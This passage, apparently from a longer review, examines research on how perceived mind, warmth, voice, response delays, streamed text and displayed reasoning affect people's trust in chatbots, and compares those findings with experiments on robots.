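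Someone who thinks that ChatGPT knows and remembers a lot has an obvious reason to believe what it says about the population of Colombia, so the link with perceived intelligence is not very surprising. As with the self-driving car called Iris, the questions about mind are close to questions about whether the machine is good at its job.

People who took more advice didn't necessarily use it well. Each question had only two options, so whenever a person disagreed with the advice, exactly one of them was right. The published averages for accuracy and switching imply that people switched to right advice about 60% of the time and to wrong advice about 57% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart. The task gave them no feedback. It is unclear whether the people who thought ChatGPT was intelligent accepted more right advice, more wrong advice, or both.

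### Machines, tools and companions

To test whether people rely more on a system that seems to have a mind, researchers have to change how people see it. Chen and colleagues did this with three videos, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator and mostly the same content. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Three groups each saw one of the videos, and a fourth saw none.

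In the first experiment, 470 people with little knowledge of AI then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, using a seven-point scale. The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, from 4.47 in the other groups to 5.00, and the average for emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15. It made no difference to ratings of physical capacities, such as feeling tired. The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on any of the ratings.

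Seeing more of a mind in language models didn't make people report more trust in them. People who saw the companion video rated their trust in the models' outputs at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for those who saw the tool video. In Colombatto and colleagues' survey, however, people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more trust. This may be because some people tend to give high ratings on both questions, rather than because seeing a mind increases trust.

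Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 other people and measured reliance. Each person answered eight hard factual questions, and before each one they saw an answer from Theta, the fictional AI that Kim and colleagues had used. The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models. But people agreed with Theta 76% of the time without a video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video. These differences weren't significant.

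This null result is compatible with a real but small effect. In the same experiment, people who rated cognitive capacities one point higher had about 1.18 times the odds of agreeing with Theta, while ratings of emotional capacities didn't significantly predict agreement. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point in the first experiment. Even if the relation between cognitive ratings and agreement were entirely causal, a half-point increase would raise agreement from 75% to only about 76.5%. With 150 people per group, the experiment couldn't reliably detect a difference that small.

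Working with Theta also lowered people's ratings of language models' cognitive capacities. Among those who had watched the companion video, people who gave their ratings before answering the questions averaged 5.8, and people who gave them afterward averaged 5.4. In the tool group, the averages were 5.3 and 4.8. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, so a few minutes of bad answers may have partly undone the impression the video gave. Colombatto and colleagues found no such drop, perhaps because their participants saw only the name of a country, with no reasoning to criticize.

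### Noticing contradictions

The machine video did affect which answers people accepted. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of its contradictory ones. After the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%. One of the contradictory answers indicated that scuba diving at the sunken city of Port Royal was possible, then that the government had completely banned it, then that licensed companies ran tours there.

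This is moderation, because the video strengthened the relation between how consistent an answer was and how much people relied on it. The overall averages, 75% with the machine video and 76% without a video, would not show this effect. It would improve calibration only if contradictory answers are more likely to be wrong.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, half of the consistent answers and half of the contradictory answers were correct, so a contradiction didn't indicate whether Theta's final answer was right. As a result, participants got about 45% of questions right with either kind of answer. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better sign that an answer is wrong.

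The table shows the difference this makes for 100 consistent and 100 contradictory answers, assuming that people respond only to consistency. It uses the machine group's agreement rates and those of the other groups, which average roughly 84% for consistent answers and 64% for contradictory ones. In the last two rows, 80 of the consistent answers and 40 of the contradictory ones are right, the same split as for the packing arm's smooth and paused boxes.

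| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions mean nothing, other groups | 74 | 74 |
| Contradictions mean nothing, machine video | 72 | 72 |
| Contradictions suggest errors, other groups | 93 | 55 |
| Contradictions suggest errors, machine video | 92 | 52 |

When contradictions suggest errors, people who watch the five-minute machine video accept three or four fewer wrong answers than they otherwise would, and almost as many right ones. If contradictions don't suggest errors, the video only makes people slightly less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. The benefit is modest, but it may be larger with a real chatbot that can answer follow-up questions. People wanted to ask one about 43% of the contradictory answers, compared with 22% of the consistent ones, but Theta couldn't reply.

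The machine video hadn't clearly reduced perceived mind, so this benefit shouldn't be credited to such a reduction. The video explained how a model produces text, and people who understand that may be quicker to suspect that a fluent paragraph is wrong.

### Warmth and competence

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, changed how a language model behaved, whereas Chen and colleagues changed only what people had heard about language models. The 115 participants, whose average age was 21, had more than 2,000 exchanges in total with Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

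The researchers instructed the chatbot to show two qualities, each at a low, medium or high level, and each person tried all nine combinations. For about half the participants, the qualities were warmth and competence. For the rest, they were cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). The table shows how much average ratings on a seven-point scale rose from the low to the high level of each quality.

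| Quality | Rise in human-likeness | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Competence | Not significant | 2.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Affective empathy | 0.5 | Not significant |

People trusted a chatbot much more when it was competent, although it didn't seem more human to them. It did seem more human when it appeared to share their feelings (affective empathy), but this didn't increase their trust. These results fit Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people's reliance on an AI relates differently to how much it seems to think and how much it seems to feel. Similarly, people who discussed healthy living or relationships found the chatbot more human-like than those who discussed biology or history did, but they didn't trust it significantly more.

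Competence had a large effect mostly because the least competent version was so bad. Trust rose by 2.0 points between low and medium competence, but by only 0.3 between medium and high. Few people would choose a chatbot told to be incompetent, so the 0.3-point rise is a better guide to differences between real products. Still, going from medium to high warmth added almost nothing.

Kadambi and colleagues measured trust only by questionnaire. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) also measured behaviour, with 2,400 people in six countries. Each person chatted with a version of GPT-4o for four or five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a name, used emojis and casual language, varied its response speed, showed empathy and asked friendly questions. The least human-like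 version had a robot icon and kept to the facts.

People rated the most human-like version about 0.4 points out of 5 higher on human-likeness and sent it more messages, but they didn't think it was more intelligent or competent. In an investment game with real incentives, they entrusted almost the same amount to both versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. A further test ruled out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more, which is much better evidence of no effect than a non-significant result alone.

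Investing points with a chatbot is different from believing what it reports, though. A person might send it no points because they don't expect it to return any, but still accept its figure for the population of Germany.

The overall average may also hide differences between countries. The most human-like version raised stated trust in Brazil, while a version with the human-like appearance but a factual manner lowered it in Japan. But each version had about 100 people per country, and the study compared several countries and outcomes, so some differences like these could arise by chance.

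Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth raised trust, while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like design didn't. One possible reason is that Kadambi and colleagues' participants saw every version and could compare a cold chatbot with a warm one, while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants each saw only one. Warmth also slightly raised perceived competence in the smaller study, by 0.4 points, which may explain the higher trust.

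A chatbot's warmth changed people's behaviour in the experiment that most resembles looking something up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Three of the six answers were wrong. People could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

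People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. The researchers think this was probably because of uncertainty. If warmth didn't also raise agreement with right answers, it made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is more troubling than a general rise in trust. But the same pattern could appear if people already accepted nearly all the right answers, because agreement with those had little room to rise.

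Being able to check answers didn't solve the problem. Whether people checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some people always checked and others never did. Checking with another AI was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web searches weren't.

### Voices, pronouns and product descriptions

A chatbot's voice strongly suggests a person behind the words, but it seems to have only a limited effect on trust. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people ask a simulated language model 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some people only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them out. Everyone got the same answers, except that some began with "Here's what I found" and others with "Here's what the system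 found".

The voice made the system seem more human by less than one point out of 25, and people rated its answers as more accurate. The voice had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the system overall. One reason could be that people rated accuracy 20 times but trustworthiness only once, so a smaller effect could be detected in the accuracy ratings. The voice also didn't change how often people said they would check an answer with another source.

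Saying "I" didn't make the system seem more human. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but made answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. These effects go in opposite directions for no obvious reason, so it would be unwise to design a product around either.

People who found the system more human-like rated it as much more trustworthy. But the human-likeness score included a rating of competence, so some of that relation came from how human-likeness was measured.

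A follow-up by Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested the same two cues with 1,530 adults from four generations. According to a summary from Google Research, voice again raised perceived human-likeness and accuracy, and this effect did not differ between generations. The word "I" again had no general effect.

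Counting pronouns is therefore a poor way to judge how human a chatbot seems. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, gave four models 690 simulated requests to judge who was in the wrong in an everyday conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash used first-person words in 84% of its answers and GPT-4.1 Mini in only 12%, yet GPT-4.1 Mini scored higher on a computer measure of human-like style. (Ayad and Mitra didn't test how users reacted.)

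A system can also seem like an agent because of how other people describe it. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of imaginary products, such as two personal assistants. One description in each pair used human-like language and the other didn't, and the researchers varied which product got which. When people chose the product they would trust for themselves, they picked the one with the human-like description 51% of the time, which isn't significantly different from half.

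Some of the descriptions used verbs that imply agency, such as "monitor" and "choose". For personal assistants, 56% of people preferred the product described this way, compared with 43% for drones. But when Inie and colleagues described the same assistants as thinking and knowing, 56% also preferred that description, so people seem to have been reacting to human-like language in general. The drone result may be a fluke, since the researchers compared many pairs.

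Perhaps people are happier to let an assistant choose a calendar slot than to let a drone choose where to fly. The participants were also only choosing between short advertisements for fictional products. Several wrote that they distrusted both products and had picked the one that could do less damage.

### Why ratings and behaviour differ

In Colombatto and colleagues' results, the relation between attributed consciousness and trust weakened and then reversed as the measure got closer to an actual decision. Attributed consciousness had a correlation of 0.25 with trust in ChatGPT in general, 0.11 with trust on the country questions and −0.10 with taking its advice. This pattern may help explain the gap between what people say and what they do.

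Stated trust did correlate with advice-taking, at 0.58 when the question was about this task and 0.41 when it was about ChatGPT in general. If attributed consciousness were related to advice-taking only through general trust, we would expect a correlation of about 0.25 × 0.41 = 0.10. The actual correlation was −0.10, so something else about the people who saw ChatGPT as conscious must have been associated with taking less advice.

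The way people use rating scales could explain part of the link between perceived consciousness and trust. Someone who tends to drag every slider to the right will give high ratings for both, even if the two beliefs are unrelated. A yes-or-no decision about Colombia and Germany is less susceptible to this habit. Researchers could check for it by adding a few sliders on unrelated subjects.

Decisions also depend on what other information a person has. Chen and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer, such as whether basal or reflex tears are produced in larger quantities. A person who doesn't know the answer may go along with Theta while thinking poorly of it. They would be freer to act on their distrust if they knew the subject or could look up the answer.

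People may prefer one adviser to another but act the same way if both give the same advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people rated an AI's advice about a charitable donation more highly than a human's, but they donated about as much in either case, and about as much as people with no adviser. When the advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90. The comparison is also imperfect because only 64% of people with a human adviser believed the adviser was human.

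A questionnaire can suggest a change in reliance that isn't there, and it can also miss a real one, as it did in the pill-packing experiment. Records of real chats don't fully solve this problem, because they show what users write next but little about what users privately believe or later decide (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026).

### Trivia, low stakes and older models

Most of these experiments used questions that didn't matter to the people answering them. Yazan and colleagues paid participants 10p per question answered, and the participants in Chen and colleagues' study had no need to know about Port Royal. With more at stake, people might check more and be less easily swayed by a warm manner. But they might also be more anxious and want a reassuring adviser, which would have the opposite effect.

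The sessions were also short. A four-minute chat about food can't show what happens when someone has confided in the same chatbot for a year, and a single video can't show the effect of hearing every day that AI systems are companions, or that they are only machines.

The systems were also much less accurate than current ones. The advice about countries was right 62% of the time, and Theta was designed to be right half the time. Suppose a warm manner makes someone accept 20 more answers out of every 400, regardless of quality. About ten of those extra answers will be wrong if the system is right half the time, but only about one will be wrong if it is right 95% of the time. The greater danger with an accurate system is that people stop looking for its rare errors, which an experiment with eight questions can hardly detect.

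People's ideas about language models are also changing. Chen and colleagues' participants attributed less cognitive capacity to language models in August 2025 (an average of 5.2) than a similar group had in November 2024 (5.6), although the models had improved in the meantime.

Colombatto and colleagues suspect that whether an AI system seems to have emotions could matter more when people want advice about a relationship or their mental health. That is plausible, since an adviser that seems to understand grief may be more convincing on the subject than one that seems only to have read about it. Kadambi and colleagues included relationship advice and found that personal topics made the chatbot seem more human and made people feel closer to it, but didn't raise their trust. They didn't record whether anyone took the advice.

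## Where do findings about robots stop applying to machine learning systems?

Machine learning systems are programs that find patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Language models are one kind, and the software that reads labels for the packing arm is probably another, so robots and machine learning systems overlap. The robot experiments are distinctive because the machine was usually in the room, its signal followed a rule that a designer had chosen, and people could partly see how well it worked. A finding should carry over to an AI system only if the system meets the conditions that produced the finding. Few experiments have checked this directly, so much of the comparison rests on inference.

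### A body in the room

Robots tend to be more persuasive when they share a room with people, which most AI systems can't do. Someone who throws books in the bin because a robot beside them asked might well ignore the same request from a chatbot.

The pill-packing result may depend less on the robot having a body. If people shipped more packages because a delay is hard to read precisely, vague wording could have the same effect. A reader who can't tell "pretty sure" from "fairly sure" can't apply a 95% threshold, and may just sort answers into sure and unsure. But this assumes that imprecision caused the result, which is the most likely explanation but isn't confirmed.

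A chatbot without a body can still seem like an agent. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, sort the features that make a system seem human into four kinds: looks, language, behaviour and apparent reasoning. Software without a body has few behavioural features, because it can act only through steps such as planning a task or calling another program, but it may have plenty of the other three. Macrine also cites research in which babies too young to talk treated conversational turn-taking as a sign of an agent, even in things that didn't look human. A chatbot has no camera head to follow a worker's hands, but it responds to what the user has just written, which may be an equally strong cue that it is an agent.

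Giving a system a body doesn't reliably raise trust in it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites studies that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and a virtual version of it, or between a robot and a smart speaker. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared language-model agents that had only a voice with ones that also had an animated human figure. Trust averaged 7.5 out of 10 for the voice alone and 7.05 with the figure. This doesn't show that the figure lowered trust, because ratings within each group typically varied by more than a point and a half, but there is no sign that the figure raised it. The result is also weak evidence about robots, because an animated figure isn't physically present.

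### How trust changes with use

*Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Glikson and Woolley, 2020) reviews experiments on trust in three kinds of AI: robots, virtual agents such as chatbots, and AI embedded in other software, where people may not notice it. Trust in robots tended to start low and rise with experience, while trust in virtual and embedded AI more often started high and fell.

These opposite trends could come from the same kind of learning. Suppose that a robot and a program are each right 80% of the time, and that with each use a person closes a tenth of the gap between their trust and the machine's accuracy:

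new trust = old trust + 0.1 × (0.8 − old trust)

In an invented example, someone whose trust in the robot starts at 0.5 reaches 0.70 after ten uses and 0.79 after thirty, while someone whose trust in the program starts at 0.95 falls to 0.85 and then 0.81. A large difference in first impressions could almost vanish in this way as users gain experience. Most of the experiments on robots and chatbots lasted a single session, when any such difference would be close to its largest.

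The pattern is uncertain because some of the studies behind it counted liking a system, or a general opinion of AI, as trust. A person can come to like a robot without believing more of its readings.

Later research partly supports it. *Responsible Personalisation* describes work by Van Maris and colleagues in which people trusted a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. However, trust did not differ significantly between the robot and its virtual counterpart, so the robot's body may not explain the rise. In the experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues, trust in the AI dropped once errors began, which also fits the pattern for software, but the whole task had only 36 problems.

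Chatbots also differ in how they gain trust. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* summarises research in which chatbots that acted like friends gained emotional trust early, while those that acted like servants were more likely to gain trust gradually, by doing their job well. The packing arm is much more like a servant than a friend, so a task-focused chatbot may be a better comparison for it than a chatty one.

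### Where the signal comes from

In the pill-packing experiment, a fixed rule converted the arm's confidence into a length of time, so anyone who knew the rule could time the arm and work out its confidence. The movement showed that number accurately, though the number itself might be wrong.

A language model generates a phrase like "I'm fairly sure" the same way it generates the rest of its answer, and the phrase often doesn't match the model's accuracy or its internal probabilities. A reader who understands the phrase still may not know what those probabilities were. So evidence that people can read confidence from a robot's timing doesn't show that they can learn a language model's confidence from its wording.

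An engineer could restore the missing link by using a fixed rule to show the model's probability for an answer as a number, a colour or even a delay. This is fairly easy for a multiple-choice question but harder for an open-ended one, because the model spreads its probability across the many ways of wording the same answer. The display could also mislead people if the probability were a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

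The ordinary wait for a chatbot's answer is a poor substitute for such a display, because it has many causes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, point out that difficult questions draw long answers, which take longer to generate. Busy servers also slow down answers, regardless of their content.

An invented example shows how much a busy server can weaken response time as a sign of accuracy. A model answers 60 easy questions, getting 90% right, and 40 hard ones, getting 50% right. If only the hard questions take a long time, 90% of fast answers are right and 50% of slow ones. Now suppose a busy server also slows down half of the easy answers. Of the 70 slow answers, 47 (20 hard and 27 easy) are now right, or 67%. The gap between fast and slow answers shrinks from 40 percentage points to 23. A user who checks every slow answer has to check 30 more and finds only three more mistakes.

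### Doubt or deliberation?

A pause makes a robot arm seem less confident, but people often take a chatbot's pause as a sign of thought. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing tasks, such as making up a slogan, or advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend. The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting each answer.

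| Wait | Thoughtfulness of answers (1–7) |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.8 |
| 9 seconds | 6.1 |
| 20 seconds | 6.1 |

People also rated the answers as slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. But the wait had no significant effect on how far they trusted the information, how many questions they asked or how often they copied the chatbot's text. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 said the AI seemed to be thinking or processing, and 63 said the delay made little or no difference. Some suspected a technical fault, especially after long waits. The questionnaire had no question about whether the chatbot seemed unsure, so some people may have thought it was without saying so.

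In an interview with the student newspaper Washington Square News (2026), Tan warned that a designer could slow a model down to make it appear more powerful than it is. The experiment supports the idea that slowing a model down makes its answers seem more thoughtful, but not that it makes people trust them more.

Earlier experiments found that people trust an algorithm's predictions less when they arrive slowly. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In the first two, about 600 people imagined having to predict students' success or a company's sales. They read that a colleague or an algorithm had made a prediction, either "immediately" or "after a long pause". They judged a colleague's slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones, but an algorithm's slow predictions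 as less accurate. The effects for algorithms were small, at 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. In a later study with real incentives, people were also more willing to rely on an algorithm's quick sports predictions than on its slow ones.

Efendić and colleagues explain this by how hard people think the task is. People think prediction is hard for a person, so they see taking time as a sign of effort that should improve the result, but they think it is easy for an algorithm, so extra effort doesn't count in its favour. This explains why slowness doesn't help an algorithm, but it is a weaker explanation of why slowness hurts.

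The same idea could reconcile the robot and chatbot results. Reading a label should be easy for a machine, so an arm that pauses over one looks unsure. Advising a friend about a career change seems to need thought, so a chatbot that takes nine seconds to do it looks careful. If so, the difference comes from the task. A chatbot that took nine seconds to name the capital of France would also look unsure.

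Another possible reason is that Tan and colleagues gave each person the same wait before every answer, so a long wait couldn't single out one answer as doubtful. People in the pill-packing experiment saw the arm handle some boxes quickly and others slowly, and the people who judged predictions also experienced both speeds. If a chatbot answered nine questions immediately and then took 20 seconds over the tenth, people might well think it was unsure of its last answer. Researchers could test both explanations by varying the wait within a conversation, for easy questions and hard ones.

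### Watching an answer appear

Most chatbots display an answer word by word as they generate it. This is perhaps the closest ordinary text comes to an embodied display, because the user sees the machine at work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng studied the effect of this display using compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. When a model had already answered the same question, the website randomly either generated a new answer or showed the stored one almost instantly.

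The 265 texts that visitors saw in both forms won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant versions incorrect and superficial more often, although the wording was identical. So the way an answer appears can change what people think of its content, as a robot's movement can. But the votes measured which of two answers people preferred, and people can prefer an answer without believing it.

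It's also unclear whether the gradual text did better because it seemed to come from an agent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng suggest that people may give credit for work they can see, or may simply find gradual text easier to follow, but their results don't distinguish between these explanations. Once the text was appearing, doubling the wait gave an answer no detectable advantage, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points. The longer wait also made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask another question.

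Some models also display their reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people made decisions with an AI's help. They knew a crucial fact, a measure of personality fit, and had been told that the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. As with the speed of the text, whether the AI showed any reasoning mattered more than how much it showed.

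A hesitating arm's pauses are meant to make the worker more careful with doubtful readings. The displayed reasoning had almost the opposite effect, making people defer more when they had good reason to defer less. Xiao and colleagues also warn that a model's output can suggest inner deliberation even when none is taking place. A robot that looks at a label a second time at least gets another chance to read it.

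### Does a neural network adapt?

Of the three criteria for agency, adaptability is the hardest to apply to machine learning. Jackson and Williams argue that a deep neural network, the kind of program behind language models, doesn't meet it at the developer's level. A network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. They argue that when the network learns, fixed code updates these weights, which are part of its stored state, but the rules for going from one state to the next stay the same. It's hard to understand how a network's state produces its behaviour, but they consider this a sign of opacity rather than adaptability.

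A very simple learning system shows where this argument is open to question. Suppose the packing arm gives each label a smudge score, s, and pauses if

s × w > 1

where w is a weight that starts at 1. A label with a smudge score of 0.8 gives 0.8, so the arm doesn't pause. The worker finds a mistake and corrects the arm, and the software raises w to 1.5. The next label with the same score gives 1.2, so the arm pauses.

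The arm can be accurately described in two ways. We can treat w as part of the rule, in which case the worker's correction changed the rule and the arm is adaptable. We can also treat w as part of the arm's state, in which case the rule was always "multiply s by w, and add 0.5 to w after a correction", and it hasn't changed.

Jackson and Williams treat learning as a change in a network's state, its weights, while its code stays fixed. But someone could describe a person the same way, since experience changes the connections in a brain while the laws of chemistry stay the same. Jackson and Williams accept that people are adaptable, and they reject as useless any level of abstraction at which nothing is an agent. They would therefore need a reason to treat weights as state but not the connections in a brain. Their argument about fixed code doesn't provide one, because the brain also changes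 according to fixed laws.

The argument works better for a language model that adapts within a conversation. If a user asks for metric units, the model will probably use them from then on, because it computes each reply from the conversation so far, which now includes the request. This looks like learning, but the model's weights haven't changed. Some products also save notes from earlier conversations and add them to the model's input, which makes the apparent learning last longer without changing the weights.

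Retraining does change a language model's weights, and developers sometimes use people's conversations or ratings to do it. This is the strongest reason to call the model adaptable at the developer's level. To a user, though, it may hardly look like learning, because the change comes with a new version, perhaps months later, and reflects many people's feedback. So a model can seem adaptable to a user while its weights are fixed, and later change without the user connecting the change to their own corrections.

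Reliance probably depends most on whether people think a correction will last. A user who corrects a chatbot's figure may check its later figures less, even though a new conversation without saved notes starts from the same weights and so loses the correction. A worker who corrects a packing arm that stores corrections has better reason to check less. This is a guess about behaviour, and the robot experiments can't settle it.

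### When the machine stops being new

Many predictions about robots rest on the CASA theory, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated one of the theory's founding experiments. Participants learned facts about American culture from a computer, took a test on it, and then saw it display praise for its own teaching. They rated the computer's performance either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room.

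| Experiment | Rated on the same computer | Rated on a different computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1994, 20 people | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 2022, 132 people | 5.7 | 5.7 |

In 1994, people rated a computer more highly when they entered their ratings on that computer than when they gave them elsewhere, as if out of politeness. In 2022, the difference was gone. Heyselaar concludes that people may respond socially to a technology only while it's new, which would mean that they will eventually stop responding this way to robots and chatbots too.

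Heyselaar also mentions that people now expect computers to share data, so the participants may have assumed that the first computer had access to what they entered on the second, and been polite on both. The averages give this some support, because both groups in 2022 gave ratings like those of the polite group in 1994. The spread of the answers also gives some support. The original researchers expected it to be smaller when people were being polite, and in 1994 it was 2.0 for the polite group and 2.5 for the other. In 2022 the corresponding figures were 2.2 and 2.1. But the later participants were students in the Netherlands and the earlier ones were at Stanford, so comparing their scores directly is risky.

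The idea that novelty explains the effect is also weak because it can fit almost any result without a separate measure of how new a technology feels to people. To account for mixed results in earlier research, Heyselaar treats a lost robot in 2016 as new technology, but robots in 2021 and a text chatbot in 2003 as no longer new.

Researchers disagree about what the failed replication means for newer systems. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should hold for language models because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 study, found that a human-like conversational style still made a chatbot feel more like a social presence, although the effects were generally smaller than in the original. The smaller effects are consistent with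 a fading response, but two studies are too few to show a trend.

*One size fits all?* reports that people didn't behave as considerately towards robots as towards other people, even after the researchers had adapted the task and its materials for robots. This counts against the idea that people treat robots exactly like humans, but it doesn't rule out a weaker social response.

Familiarity might also change social habits instead of ending them. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised theory in which people gradually develop separate habits for machines, replacing the ones they learned with other people. Macrine, by contrast, predicts that social responses depend on how fully a system reproduces the signals of a living speaker, however new it is. Following a group of first-time chatbot users for a year could help decide between these views,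 because their social responses should fade if novelty is the cause and persist if Macrine is right.

The replication tested only politeness, so it doesn't show whether people are still more persuaded by a computer when they expect to share its evaluation. That older result is more relevant to trust in data. Still, the replication is a good reason not to assume that people who use a chatbot every day will react like people meeting a robot for the first time.

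### Fluent but uneven

The finding that a robot's performance matters more than its appearance should carry over to AI systems if people can see how well the system performs. People can see when a robot turns clumsily, but a language model's mistakes can be harder to notice because it can write just as smoothly about subjects it often gets wrong as about those it handles well.

People do notice some errors. In *But it sounded confident*, people rated their trust in a chatbot's medical advice about two points lower when the advice was inaccurate. Age, self-rated health literacy and previous use of chatbots for medical advice made no significant difference. But voters on the French website were more likely to call an answer incorrect just because it had appeared all at once. People's judgments of accuracy seem to reflect both the content and its delivery.

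People also adjust their trust to the type of task, as they did with the iCub robot. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethics, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often doubted the robot's moral understanding, and one found it "useful for intel" but did "not particularly trust it for advice".

But a language model's strengths may not match people's ideas of what machines are good at, and then a good record in one subject can mislead users about another. Suppose a model is right about chemistry 95% of the time and about local building rules 60% of the time. A user who has come to trust it on chemistry accepts its next 100 answers on building rules. At one minute per check and five per mistake, as before, the user loses 200 minutes to the 40 wrong answers, while checking all 100 would have taken 100 minutes. The packing arm's worker can see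 that a label is smudged and the reading may be wrong, but nothing about a question on building rules shows the user that the model is less reliable there.

### Robots run by language models

Some robots now use a language model to decide what to say or do, so they combine a body with the model's fluent wording and uneven accuracy. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that language models often make people trust and rely on robots too much. People trust these robots more easily because of their personalised behaviour, awareness of social norms and human-likeness, but invented facts and inconsistent reasoning make it harder to match that trust to the robot's reliability. According to the review, short trials can't show how trust changes once such a robot becomes part of a household.

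*Responsible Personalisation* raises the related concern that a physical body can make a system's adaptive behaviour more persuasive. It cites a study by Leyzberg and colleagues in which a personalised tutor led to greater learning gains as a physical robot than as a voice or a virtual character. Learning more from a good tutor isn't over-reliance, but people who learn more from a robot may also pick up more of its mistakes.

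In *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), people worked with a robot that gave spoken instructions and pointed at objects. Either a language model or a script controlled the robot. Ratings of perceived confidence averaged 5.6 with the language model and 4.4 with the script. No other rating differed significantly, and with several comparisons, this difference (p = 0.039) could be due to chance. Participants described the language model's responses as clear, but some complained of inappropriate answers and long delays. One participant couldn't tell whether the robot had reacted slowly or they had caused the delay themselves.

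Delays from a language model's processing would be a serious problem for a robot that pauses to signal doubt. If a model added three seconds to the arm's response in the pill-packing experiment, a box at 95% confidence would look like one at about 68% under the arm's timing rule. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that long delays in robots and virtual characters often make people uncomfortable and can make them think something has gone wrong.

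Designers can fill a robot's delay with speech. A simple filler such as "uh" can make the robot seem less intelligent, but more complex fillers can soften the effect of the delay without doing so. A packing arm could use a phrase or a light to mark processing time, so that a silent pause would still signal doubt. Workers would have to learn the difference, and the design would need testing.

The table gives a tentative view of which findings about robots also apply to machine learning systems. Chatbot experiments directly support the entry about questionnaires. The other entries rest at least partly on inference.

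| Finding about robots | Chatbots | Robots run by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the room makes a robot more persuasive | Doesn't apply | Probably applies |
| Performance affects trust more than appearance | Probably applies where people can see errors | Probably applies where people can see errors |
| A pause suggests doubt | Often suggests thought instead | Unclear, since processing also causes pauses |
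| People treat an imprecise signal as simply "sure" or "unsure" | May apply to vague wording | May apply to both wording and movement |
| Questionnaires and behaviour can disagree | Applies | Probably applies |

A direct test could present one language model through a robot arm, a speaker and a text window. Each would give the same readings of the same boxes, with the same stated confidence and delays. People would decide which boxes to open and later find out which readings were wrong. If they accepted more readings from the arm, its physical form would be the likely reason. To test whether perceived agency was responsible, the researchers would also have to vary how much the arm seemed to act by itself.
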